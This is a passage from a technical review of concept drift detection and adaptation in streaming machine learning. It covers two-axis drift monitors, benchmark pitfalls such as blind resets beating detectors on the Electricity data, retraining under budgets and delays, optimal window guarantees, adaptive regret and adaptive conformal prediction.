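In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the match between model and data. On electricity prices, a single rule-based learner with KSWIN raised an alarm after the real drift in 84 percent of runs and seldom after virtual drift. It detected the real drift in only 18 percent of runs on forest data and 1 percent on SEA. A boosted ensemble with KSWIN always detected the real drift on the electricity data, but it also raised alarms in most periods with virtual drift and in more than half of those with no change. Hinder and colleagues suggest first finding possible change points without labels, then testing whether the labels also changed at those points.

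### A monitor with two measurements

Oda's two-axis monitor, published in September 2026, tries to identify the type of drift directly. It compares a reference window with a recent one. Let Z record which window an example comes from. The information that an example carries about Z has two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first term measures how much information the inputs give about the window. The second measures how much the label adds, and is exactly zero if P(Y|X) hasn't changed. To estimate them, the monitor trains two classifiers to predict the window, much as D3 does, one from the inputs alone and the other from the inputs and the label. The drop in log-loss from adding the label estimates the second term.

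When Y = X becomes Y = 1 − X, the first classifier can only guess, so the first term is 0. The second classifier is always right, so the second term takes its maximum value, ln 2 or 0.69. The monitor reports one of three results:

- Real drift, if the second term is clearly above its threshold. The response is to retrain.
- Virtual drift, if only the first term is. The response is to keep the model, or to reweight or recalibrate it.
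- Incomparable, if the first term exceeds 90 percent of ln 2. The windows then hardly overlap, so the data can't show whether the old relationship still holds. The response is to collect more data.

Oda tested the monitor on 40 streams: 20 with real drift, ten with virtual drift and ten with none. The monitor made no mistakes, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 9 percent. Detection delays ranged from 500 to 1,650 examples. A D3-style detector found the virtual drift but missed every real drift. On the streams with virtual drift, retraining at every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

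These error rates may not hold for fraud. In the first section's example, the harmless rise in online payments gives a first term of 0.05, while the tenfold increase in shop fraud gives a second term of only 0.0017 because fraud is still rare. The monitor would need a great many labels to distinguish such a small term from noise. It can also report virtual drift as real drift if its first classifier is too weak to detect how the inputs have changed, because the second classifier may then use the label to compensate.

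### What a small labelled sample adds

A monitor can use inputs alone to detect that the data have become unfamiliar, and in which region. It can also estimate how much accuracy has dropped as a result, provided the old relationship between inputs and labels still holds. Checking that relationship requires labels, but sometimes very few. For example, after Y = X reverses, one label is enough to show that a model that used to be always right no longer is.

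Suppose a model's past error rate is known to be 10 percent, and an auditor checks 33 recent predictions chosen at random. If seven or more are wrong, the auditor concludes that the model has become worse. The auditor will reach this conclusion 4 percent of the time if nothing has changed and 91 percent of the time if the error rate has risen to 30 percent. When errors are rare, the auditor needs a far larger sample. Detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 percent about as reliably takes more than 6,000 labels. Auditors who repeat the check every day need to require more errors before concluding that the model has become worse, to avoid frequent false alarms.

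The STUDD experiments also suggest that a detector can work without every label. Error-based detection ranked as well with a random half of the labels as with all of them. Delaying labels without removing any did little harm, but the delay was at most 500 examples and affected only detection, since the system could get fresh labels for retraining immediately.

Input alarms can help auditors choose which cases to check. If online payments have surged, checking more of them will show fairly quickly whether the model still works on them. Auditors still have to check some cases at random, because real drift can occur where the inputs look normal.

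A lender can't get labels early, because nobody knows yet who will repay, but partial outcomes may be available. Sanderink's models ranked shares by their expected returns over 20 days. Pooled uncertainty scores identified bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55, while a monitor that used the returns from the first part of each period reached 0.796. A lender could track missed first instalments in the same way, as long as missed instalments still predict defaults.

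## Does acting on alarms make predictions more accurate?

Many papers on drift detection have compared the accuracy of the same model with and without a detector. But on several popular streams, almost any frequent reset makes a model more accurate, whether or not anything has changed.

### Why frequent resets look good

The Electricity dataset contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales. The task is to predict whether the price is up or down compared with its recent average. This label changes slowly, so consecutive records usually share it. In the experiments for *The Window Dilemma*, a rule that only repeated the last label was right 84.8 percent of the time. Naive Bayes with ADWIN was right 82.3 percent of the time, and a Hoeffding tree with ADWIN was right 83.9 percent of the time.

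Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, work out when this happens. With two possible labels, the expected accuracy of repeating the last one is

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two labels' shares of the stream, and s₁ and s₂ are the chances that the same label comes next. On Electricity, repeating the last label has an accuracy of 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 0.85, compared with 0.58 for always predicting the more common label. Repeating is the more accurate of the two whenever the rarer label follows itself more than half the time. Only six of 16 published results on Electricity beat the repetition rule, and one of those six used only part of the data. Bifet and Gavaldà's 2007 result with ADWIN was 76.6 percent accuracy.

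Resets let a model benefit from this repetition without detecting drift. A classifier that has just been reset has trained on only a few examples, mostly with the same label, so it tends to predict that label. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, isolated the effect with a rule that resets at random and predicts the most common label since the last reset. Its accuracy rose with the number of resets, from 58 percent with none to 85 percent with a reset after every example. If neighbouring labels were independent, resetting after every example would lower accuracy from 58 to 51 percent.

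Later papers usually cite Bifet's *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) for this criticism, although Žliobaitė had made it four years earlier. Bifet showed that it also applies to real classifiers, by comparing established detectors with a fake one that raises an alarm every 60 examples. Wares, Isaacs and Elyan (2021), in *Burst detection-based selective classifier resetting*, reprint his accuracy figures:

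| Source of alarms | Naive Bayes, Electricity | Naive Bayes, Forest Covertype | Hoeffding tree, Electricity | Hoeffding tree, Forest Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 79.2% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| Page-Hinkley | 78.0% | 80.1% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| DDM | 81.2% | 88.0% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| EDDM | 84.8% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Every 60 examples | 86.2% | 88.8% | 85.5% | 88.0% |

The fake detector came first in all four comparisons, though only narrowly with the Hoeffding tree on Electricity.

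Bifet and colleagues' 2013 paper proposes a corrected score, κ+ = (p − r)/(1 − r), where p is the classifier's accuracy and r is the accuracy of repeating the last label. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does worse than repetition scores below 0. Based on figures from *The Window Dilemma*, Naive Bayes with ADWIN scores −0.16 on Electricity. Naive Bayes with blind resets every 60 examples was 86.3 percent accurate, scoring +0.10. Researchers can therefore use κ+ to identify a weak classifier, but not to determine whether the timing of the resets mattered. To test the timing, they need to compare the detector with equally frequent blind resets.

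The correction also assumes that the previous label is available before the next prediction. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that the correction doesn't suit methods designed to work without labels.

Wares and colleagues propose blocking a reset when labels have recently begun to repeat more often. On Electricity, this reduced the accuracy of blind resets from 86 to about 76 percent. They count the drop as a success because a detector that detects nothing shouldn't rank first, but someone who only needs price predictions would prefer the higher accuracy.

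### Is drift detection ill-posed?

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. Drift has occurred between times i and j if the distributions D_i and D_j differ, but the stream supplies only one example from each. A detector therefore splits the examples from i to j at some point k, and treats the older part as a sample from D_i and the newer part as a sample from D_j. How well the two parts represent these distributions depends on k, and choosing the best k requires already knowing the distributions.

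Their example is a stream of normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If the detector splits this window in the middle, the older half averages about 2.5 and the newer half about 7.5. If it splits after the first ten steps, the older part averages about 0.5, close to the true starting mean, but the newer part averages only 5.5. With a steady rise, the two averages differ by about 5 wherever the split is, which is half the true change. An abrupt change does have a correct split point, k, but the detector still has to find it.

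An alarm shows only that two parts of a particular window looked different. Real data usually has no record of when drift happened, so nobody can check whether the alarm was right. Researchers often cite improved accuracy as evidence instead. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy, because frequent retraining on recent data can improve accuracy by itself. They also object that a yes-or-no alarm gives too little information to act on, since it doesn't show which inputs the change affects or whether it matters.

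Gower-Winter and colleagues are right about accuracy, as Bifet's fake detector shows. But "ill-posed" is too strong a description of detection itself, because a detector can establish that something changed without finding the best split. If all the values in a window came from one distribution, the averages of its two parts would rarely differ by more than ADWIN's threshold, wherever the split was. In the example with the rising mean, a gap of five standard deviations is overwhelming evidence of a change, and they accept that a detector might well notice it. The choice of window does distort estimates of the size and timing of the change. Detectors are hard to evaluate on real data because there is no record of the true changes, but researchers can measure false alarms and delays on streams where they control the changes.

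### Resets, schedules and forests on 11 streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared ways of adapting to drift on 11 streams, none of them purely synthetic. They paired Naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees with several detectors and reset the whole model at every alarm. They reset other copies of the same models on a schedule, usually every 60 examples.

They tested several forests as well. The adaptive random forest has detectors in its trees, while the Aggregated Mondrian Forest learns from every example without any detector. They also retrained ordinary random forests from scratch at fixed intervals, either on the examples since the last retraining or on the whole history. All methods used default settings. The table gives accuracy on three of the streams and the median rank over all 11, with lower ranks better:

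| Method | Electricity | INSECTS, abrupt | Rialto | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% | 17 |
| Naive Bayes, ADWIN | 82.3% | 63.2% | 30.3% | 16 |
| Naive Bayes, scheduled resets | 86.3% | 54.2% | 34.9% | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, never reset | 80.2% | 54.9% | 27.3% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, ADWIN | 83.9% | 61.3% | 44.5% | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, scheduled resets | 86.0% | 40.0% | 53.9% | 13 |
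| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 2 |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest | 85.0% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 3 |
| Random forest, recent data | 81.9% | 69.8% | 80.3% | 4 |
| Random forest, whole history | 78.2% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 3 |

With Naive Bayes, scheduled resets beat ADWIN on eight of the 11 streams. With the Hoeffding tree, they beat it on five.

The two INSECTS streams in the study, one with abrupt and one with incremental changes, test alarms better than Electricity does because their neighbouring labels are mostly unrelated. They have six classes, and repeating the last label is right only 25 and 16 percent of the time. On these streams, ADWIN raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with never resetting. Resetting every 60 examples lowered it by 7 to 15 points in three of the four combinations of model and stream, and raised it by less than a point in the fourth.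 Sixty examples are too few to learn six classes well, so the model never becomes accurate before it restarts. Longer intervals might have worked much better, but the study didn't try them on these streams.

The choice of classifier made more difference than the choice of detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier is often more important than whether it responds to drift. However, the classifier with the best median rank, the adaptive random forest, does respond to drift. They didn't test this forest without detectors, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from having many trees and how much from replacing them. The earlier comparison by Gomes and colleagues did separate the two effects, and replacing trees added nearly six points.

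The retrained forests were at a disadvantage because they updated only once every 50 to 5,000 examples, depending on the stream. When the adaptive random forest had to update just as rarely, its accuracy on Electricity fell from 88.3 to 81.1 percent. Under this limit, the forest retrained on the whole history beat the adaptive forest on eight of the 11 streams. Gower-Winter and colleagues infer that keeping old data is often better than forgetting it, and ask what purpose a detector serves in that case.

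Old data can make a model less accurate. On Electricity and both INSECTS streams, the forest trained only on recent data beat the one trained on everything by 3 to 7 points. Retraining on everything also takes a lot of computation. Forest Covertype has 581,012 examples, and retraining on the whole history every 5,000 examples means processing about 34 million, 58 times the length of the stream.

### When a reset pays for itself

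A reset replaces the errors of an outdated model with those of an untrained one. Suppose a new model makes 40 more errors while it learns than a fully trained model would. If the old model is frozen and a change raises its error rate from 10 to 30 percent, keeping it adds 20 errors per 100 predictions, so the reset has prevented as many errors as it caused after 200 predictions. If the error rate rises only to 12 percent, this takes 2,000 predictions, and another change may come first. If the old model keeps learning and would recover after 30 extra errors, the reset causes more errors than it prevents. A reset after a false alarm adds 40 errors.

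Vaquet and Hinder studied these trade-offs on 2,000 synthetic streams, 500 from each of four generators. Each stream had 1,000 examples and one abrupt change near the middle. The models were a Hoeffding tree, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar recent examples. All three kept learning from every example, and an alarm from ADWIN, FHDDM or KSWIN reset them. For comparison, each model was run without a detector and with an artificial one that raised an alarm exactly at the change.

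On streams from the Sine generator, where the change reversed the labels, resets clearly reduced the error rate. On the SEA streams, where the change was small, a model without a detector did about as well as one that was reset at exactly the right time. When a real detector raised a correct alarm, the error rate was higher than in either of those cases.

Vaquet and Hinder then looked for correlations between the alarms and the error rate in every combination of generator, model and detector. There were 36 combinations, but only 29 had enough data for the last row:

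| What increases | Error rate higher | Error rate lower | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| Distance from the change to the first alarm | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| Number of alarms near the change | 12 | 2 | 15 |

False alarms and repeated resets for the same change were usually associated with more prediction errors. Both exceptions for false alarms involved ADWIN.

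These correlations don't prove that the alarms caused the errors, because a stream that is hard to predict can produce both. The main analysis also counts an alarm as correct if it comes within 100 examples of the change on either side, so an alarm at a random point in the stream has a one in five chance of counting as correct. Some of the "correct" alarms on SEA were probably false alarms that happened to fall near the change. The streams are short, with only about 500 examples after the change, so the gains from a reset have little time to outweigh the accuracy lost while the learner retrains.

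Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, found the opposite, that accuracy was higher when there were more false alarms. In the main experiment, an artificial detector raised alarms at random in streams of 100,000 examples with 3 to 25 abrupt changes. Each model learned from one batch of 200 examples and then stayed frozen until the next alarm, when a new one replaced it.

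This difference in the models probably explains the opposite results. With Komorniczak's frozen models, a false alarm replaces a model trained on one small batch with another of the same kind, so little is lost. If the detector missed an earlier change, the false alarm helps by replacing an outdated model. In Vaquet and Hinder's experiments, a false alarm discards everything a model has learned since its last reset, possibly from hundreds of examples. Missed changes had the strongest link with accuracy in Komorniczak's experiment, as expected for models that can't recover by themselves.

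Which generator a study uses is a poor guide to how severe its changes are. Sine produced severe changes in Vaquet and Hinder's experiments, but when Komorniczak created changes by restarting it with a new random seed, they hardly affected accuracy.

Resetting a model can be a mistake even when the alarm is correct. Vaquet and Hinder describe a case in which the data become noisier but the best possible decision rule stays the same. For example, a sensor might start to record some labels incorrectly. The error rate rises, so ADWIN should raise an alarm, but a reset would discard a model that is still as good as any new one could be.

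### Retraining with a budget and a delay

In many organisations, a reset means training, testing and deploying a new model while the old one keeps making predictions. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* examines this delay at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, where strict quality checks and manual validation slow the release of each new model.

Dasari's *When to Retrain* simulates such delays and limits each run to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model takes effect between 3 and 2,050 examples after the decision to retrain, and no other retraining can start in the meantime. The 3,933 runs use a linear classifier trained with logistic loss. Some use synthetic streams of 10,000 examples, with drift starting halfway through, and others use streams built from real records of network traffic and loans.

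Dasari compared four policies: retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining when ADWIN raises an alarm, retraining when the recent error rate exceeds a threshold, and never retraining. When the model also learned from every example, the choice of policy hardly mattered. On the synthetic streams, accuracy after drift began was between 77.1 and 77.4 percent for all four, and never retraining did best. The longest delays made no difference either. Of 54 comparisons between policies, none met Dasari's criterion for practical significance, which required a gap of more than two percentage points. The model adapted so quickly that ADWIN triggered only about one retraining per stream under abrupt or gradual drift.

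Freezing the model between retrainings changed the results completely. These are the accuracies on the synthetic streams after the start of the drift, averaged over all budgets and the main delay settings:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
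| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining when ADWIN raised an alarm was clearly better than never retraining, but retraining on a schedule that ignored the data beat ADWIN by 9 points under abrupt drift and 16 under gradual drift. On the network data with abrupt drift, the schedule beat ADWIN by 27 points.

The schedule did best partly because the other policies used their budgets badly. The error-threshold policy retrains when more than 27 percent of the last 200 predictions are wrong. The normal error rate was 23.8 percent, and the error rate over 200 predictions has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about one measurement in seven would exceed the threshold by chance. With a delay of 11 examples, this policy used its whole budget before the drift began.

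When each retraining took 520 examples, the longer delay happened to solve this problem, because the policy couldn't use up its retrainings as quickly and still had some left for the drift. Its accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49.3 to 71.7 percent, slightly above the schedule's average. A required pause between retrainings could have the same effect without the delay. Delays can also make a schedule miss retrainings. With 20 retrainings, the schedule starts one every 500 examples, but if each takes 520, the system has to skip every second one.

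ADWIN had the opposite problem and left much of its budget unused. Its settings may be one reason. Dasari lists a window size of 500 for ADWIN but doesn't say whether this is a maximum. ADWIN normally has no maximum, and adding one would make it much worse at detecting gradual drift. Suppose a frozen model's error rate rises steadily from 24 to 50 percent over the 1,000 examples of the transition. In a window of 500, the average error rates of the older and newer parts never differ by more than about 6.5 points, while ADWIN's variance-based threshold for detecting drift is more than 20 points. Without a maximum, the window would still contain thousands of predictions from before the drift, and ADWIN would detect the rise after about 640 examples. ADWIN did trigger some retrainings under gradual drift, so a window limit may not be the whole explanation.

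Reacting quickly can also mean training the new model on outdated data. If ADWIN raises an alarm 100 examples after an abrupt change and the system retrains on the last 1,000 examples, 90 percent of them follow the old rule. The new model makes many errors, but at a steady rate, so ADWIN has no further change to detect. A system that retrains on a schedule does so again later, when more of the recent data follow the new rule.

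Alarms beat the schedule only under recurring drift, and the differences were small. The error-threshold policy's lead wasn't statistically significant. The schedule's timing was also unlucky, because a budget of ten meant retraining every 1,000 examples, which was also how often the concept switched. If both intervals started at the beginning of the stream, each new model was trained on the concept that had just ended.

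Dasari recommends continuous learning where possible, and otherwise retraining on a schedule unless the drift is recurring. This advice is based on results from one linear learner that receives every label immediately. Each update moves a linear model towards the newest example, so old examples gradually lose their influence. Naive Bayes, however, gives every example since its last reset the same weight, and a Hoeffding tree keeps its old splits. Both kept learning in *The Window Dilemma*, but ADWIN still made them more accurate on the INSECTS streams. Continuous learning therefore replaces alarms only if old examples also lose their influence on the model.

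*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) also studies model updates under a fixed budget and criticises drift detectors for using too much computation. This criticism applies less to ADWIN, whose tests take only microseconds.

### Resets against a window of recent data

The experiments on MICE also compare simpler ways to choose the labelled rows that guide its frozen network. Wu and colleagues compared a plain window of the last 1,000 rows with one that is emptied whenever DDM raises an alarm. They also tested a combination of windows of 100, 300 and 1,000 rows, which needs no detector:

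| Policy | 24 controlled streams | 30 standard synthetic streams | 29 real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 rows | 61.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Reset at DDM alarms | 84.1% | 94.8% | 81.5% |
| Three windows combined | 81.6% | 94.6% | 83.0% |

Resets raised accuracy by 22 points on the controlled streams because the concepts contradict one another, which makes old rows harmful. When each concept lasts only 500 rows, at least half of a 1,000-row window always comes from other concepts. On the real streams, resets lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average and by 9.6 in the worst case, probably because most old rows were still useful and discarding them left the network with less to learn from. The alarms came from DDM, so ADWIN might have done better or worse.

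Combining the three windows achieved almost 90 percent of the gain from resets on the controlled streams and lost only 0.3 points on the real ones. After a change, the 100-row window soon contains only new data, while the 1,000-row window remains available if nothing has changed. The combination loses little accuracy when the change is mild, and false alarms can't affect it.

Wu and colleagues' results also support the view that the type of model matters more than drift handling on many real streams. On the real streams, the network with the plain 1,000-row window was 83.3 percent accurate, compared with 76.6 percent for Streaming Random Patches and 73.4 percent for the adaptive random forest, both of which replace experts after alarms. On the controlled streams, Streaming Random Patches reached 69.5 percent and the adaptive random forest 67.7 percent, both ahead of the network with the plain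 window.

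## What can be guaranteed about predictions while the distribution moves?

Experiments measure accuracy only on the streams tested, so they cannot guarantee it on others. ADWIN's theorem gives a guarantee that also holds on untested streams, but it covers only alarms and does not limit the number of wrong predictions.

No theorem could limit a learner's error rate on every stream. If the labels become as random as fair coin flips, every model is wrong half the time on average. The available guarantees therefore limit other quantities, such as how much worse a learner does than the best model it could have used.

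### What a change costs before the alarm

If a change raises the error rate by ε after a long stable period, ADWIN needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² new examples to detect it. Each of these predictions adds ε errors on average, so the cost before the alarm is about

ε · ln(1/δ)/ε² = ln(1/δ)/ε

In the earlier example, ADWIN detected a jump in the error rate from 10 to 30 percent after 107 examples, by which time the model had made about 21 extra errors. The theorem guarantees only that ADWIN will detect the jump within about 4,200 examples, or about 840 extra errors.

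Smaller changes cause more extra errors in total because they take much longer to detect. The earlier rise from 10 to 15 percent took about 1,000 examples to detect after a long stable period, which means about 50 extra errors. If the stable period was too short for ADWIN to detect the rise, the model makes five extra errors per 100 predictions for as long as the new concept lasts.

If a concept lasts T predictions, an undetected rise of ε in the error rate adds εT errors. The rise that adds the most errors is the one ADWIN would detect just as the concept ends, where εT equals ln(1/δ)/ε. It adds about √(T · ln(1/δ)) errors. Ignoring constant factors, for T = 10,000 and δ = 0.002, this rise is 2.5 percentage points and adds about 250 errors.

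Relearning adds further errors. If a reset Hoeffding tree waits 380 examples for its first split, and its error rate during that wait is 20 percentage points higher than a trained tree's, it makes 76 more errors. Late labels add even more. All these estimates assume that errors are nearly independent and that every label eventually arrives.

### Learning from the right amount of recent data

Another kind of guarantee compares the learner with the best classifier for the current distribution. When a learner trains on the last r examples, its error combines a sampling error, which falls as r grows, and a drift error, which rises.

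Suppose the error rate of any classifier the learner could choose changes by at most Δ from one example to the next. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the sum of the two errors, up to constant factors, as

√(ν/r) + rΔ

Here ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, it is the number of inputs plus one. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best window and its error:

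r = (ν/(4Δ²))^(1/3), with a total of about 1.9 · (νΔ)^(1/3)

For a linear classifier with nine inputs, ν is 10. If error rates drift by at most one percentage point per 1,000 examples, Δ is 0.00001 and the best window has about 2,900 examples. The sampling term is 5.8 points and the drift term is 2.9. The total rises from 8.8 to 31 points if the window is ten times as long, and to 19 if it is a tenth as long. The best window length scales with the drift rate in the same way as ADWIN's window length.

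Earlier methods needed to know Δ in advance, which is rarely possible. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses the window from the data:

1. It starts with r = 1.
2. It compares error rates on the last r examples with those on the last 2r, and finds the classifier for which they differ most.
3. If this difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is an upper limit on the sampling error, it doubles r and repeats the comparison.
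4. Otherwise, or when it runs out of history, it stops and trains on the last r examples.

If the difference is small, doubling the window adds little drift error, and the extra data reduce the sampling error. A difference above 4S(r) is too large to be noise, so the distribution must have moved within the last 2r examples, and any longer window would include that movement.

With two classes, the algorithm can find the largest difference by flipping the labels of the newer r examples and training a classifier on all 2r examples. If the old rule still holds, the flipped labels conflict with the older ones, and no classifier fits both halves. If the rule has reversed, the flipped labels match the older ones, and a single classifier can fit all the examples. However, finding the best classifier exactly is computationally hard for many families of classifiers, and an approximation weakens the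 guarantee.

The adaptive algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, and Mazzetto and Upfal prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The algorithm can also beat methods that know Δ, the size of the change at each step. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the labels in two small intervals flip back and forth, so the distribution changes by Δ at every step but is never more than Δ from its current state. With Δ = 0.001, a method that relies on Δ would keep about 100 examples and guarantee an error of order 0.1. The adaptive algorithm can use the whole history, and its error approaches order 0.001.

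The constants make the guarantee weak for streams of ordinary length. Suppose there is only one classifier, its error rate jumps by 20 points, and the algorithm is allowed a 5 percent chance of failure. With standard constants, the doubling test can't detect the jump until r reaches about 28,000. ADWIN's test is far more sensitive, so the theory is more useful for deciding how a window should scale than for setting its length.

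The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent, that each one has a label, and that the family has limited flexibility. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) can give a tighter bound for values from a discrete set because it estimates the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case.

### Staying close to the best expert

Regret is a learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single decision in hindsight. Regret guarantees need no assumption about how the data arise, but when the data change, a learner can have almost no regret and still perform badly.

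*Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) illustrates this with a learner that picks a number between −1 and 1 each round, where the loss is the squared distance to a target. Suppose the target is 1 for 1,000 rounds and −1 for the next 1,000. A learner that always picks the average of past targets has almost no loss in the first half and a loss of about 2,000 in the second. The best fixed number for all 2,000 rounds is 0, which also has a total loss of 2,000, so the learner's regret is close to zero. But always picking −1 in the second half would have given no loss there.

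Hazan and Seshadhri therefore define adaptive regret, the largest regret over any unbroken stretch of the stream. A learner with low adaptive regret must do nearly as well on the second half of the stream as the best single decision for that half.

The Follow-the-Leading-History algorithm starts a new expert at every step, and each expert learns only from the data since its start. The algorithm reduces each expert's weight according to its losses and gives the new expert at step t + 1 a share of 1/(t + 1) of the total weight. To save time, it deletes most experts early, on a schedule that keeps a mix of short and long histories. For example, the expert from step 1,000 lasts 33 steps, while the one from step 1,024 lasts 4,097. The number of active experts therefore grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

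The adaptive regret after T steps is at most of order (log T)², which is about 190 for a million steps if we ignore the constant. Since the loss per step is at most 1 here, the bound guarantees nothing over a stretch of 100 steps, but over 100,000 steps it limits the extra loss to about 0.002 per step. The algorithm needs the outcome after every step and a suitably curved loss, such as the logarithmic loss in portfolio selection. For convex losses in general, regret grows with the square root of the number of steps. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives a general way to turn standard low-regret algorithms into ones that are close to optimal on every interval.

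An ensemble that predicts almost as well as its best expert still predicts poorly if all the experts are poor. If every expert errs 45 percent of the time after a change, an ensemble with the same error rate has zero regret.

Wu and colleagues prove that the slower layer of MICE, the method with stored experts, can never have a much higher loss than the plain window of 1,000 recent rows, whatever the labels are. They measure loss from 0 to 1 and reduce the weight of each older batch by another 10 percent. The layer's weighted total loss can then exceed the window's by at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Because the weights add up to at most 10, this allows an average excess of about 0.14 per batch over a long run. The guarantee is limited because the plain window does badly just after an old concept returns, and the bound would allow MICE to do just as badly. Its better results there depend on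 having stored the right rows.

### Prediction sets that hold their average

A model can also express its uncertainty by predicting a set of values, such as "between 80 and 120 sales tomorrow". Conformal prediction uses past errors to choose how large these sets are. For 90 percent coverage, it makes the interval wide enough to have contained the true value in about 90 percent of past cases. This works if past and future examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drift breaks that assumption.

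Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and α_t the rate the method currently uses to set the width. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. With their step size, γ = 0.005, a short run looks like this:

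| Prediction | α_t | Share of past errors the interval covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 90.00% | miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 90.45% | miss |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 90.90% | hit |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 90.85% | miss |
| 5 | 0.0870 | 91.30% | hit |

The coverage guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If α_t falls below 0, the method predicts every possible value, so it can't miss and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty and the next miss is certain. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Every surplus miss moves it down by γ, which limits how many can accumulate. After T predictions,

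|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ)

The bound holds without any assumption about the data, but the method needs the outcome of every prediction. With the settings above, the right-hand side of the bound is 181/T, so guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 predictions, or about 72 years of daily stock forecasts.

Coverage was much better than this in practice. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over two-year windows. For the four stocks they highlight, the coverage of adaptive intervals stayed as close to 90 percent as it would if each interval had an independent 10 percent chance of missing. Without the correction, coverage moved far from 90 percent, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose these four stocks because the uncorrected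 method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

A two-year average can hide a bad month, since twenty misses in a row lower coverage over 500 days by less than four points. If old errors suddenly become useless for predicting new ones, the method can miss 23 times in a row before α_t drops below 0. Its prediction sets then include every possible value for several steps. If the old errors stay useless, the method can settle into a cycle of one miss followed by nine sets that contain every possible value, which gives exactly 90 percent coverage but no useful predictions.

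A larger γ shortens the run of misses but makes the intervals fluctuate more. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that some of this fluctuation is unavoidable if the long-run miss rate has to be very close to its target. Even a perfect method, with exactly a 10 percent chance of a miss each time, would typically be about 300 misses away from the expected 100,000 after a million predictions. Adaptive conformal inference limits the difference to 181, so it has to make some intervals too wide or too narrow to balance the count.

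Gui and colleagues consider guarantees that keep average coverage within a constant times T^(−β) of the target. They find a sharp boundary at β = 1/2. Up to that point, a method can meet the guarantee on every stream and, if the data are stable, match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction at each step, up to constant factors. Their method does this by overriding the ordinary intervals only when the number of misses would otherwise go outside its limits. Beyond β = 1/2, stricter guarantees make coverage at individual steps worse. The original method with a constant γ has β = 1.

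The override protects the long-run count but doesn't ensure fast recovery after a shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method intended to restore coverage soon after a change.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

Some monitors combine a definition of harm with strict control of false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only when a model's risk, its average loss, has clearly risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper limit U for the risk before deployment and a lower limit L_t for the average risk since deployment, and raise an alarm when

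L_t > U + tolerance

The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. ADWIN's δ limits the probability of a false alarm only at a single time step. An ordinary confidence limit can't guarantee this over the whole run either. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated one with a 10 percent error level as data arrived, the chance that it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10 percent.

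In a test with handwritten digits, the tolerance was ten percentage points and the images were distorted in several ways. Of these distortions, only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered an alarm, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. A monitor that compared the images themselves could have raised alarms for the harmless distortions too.

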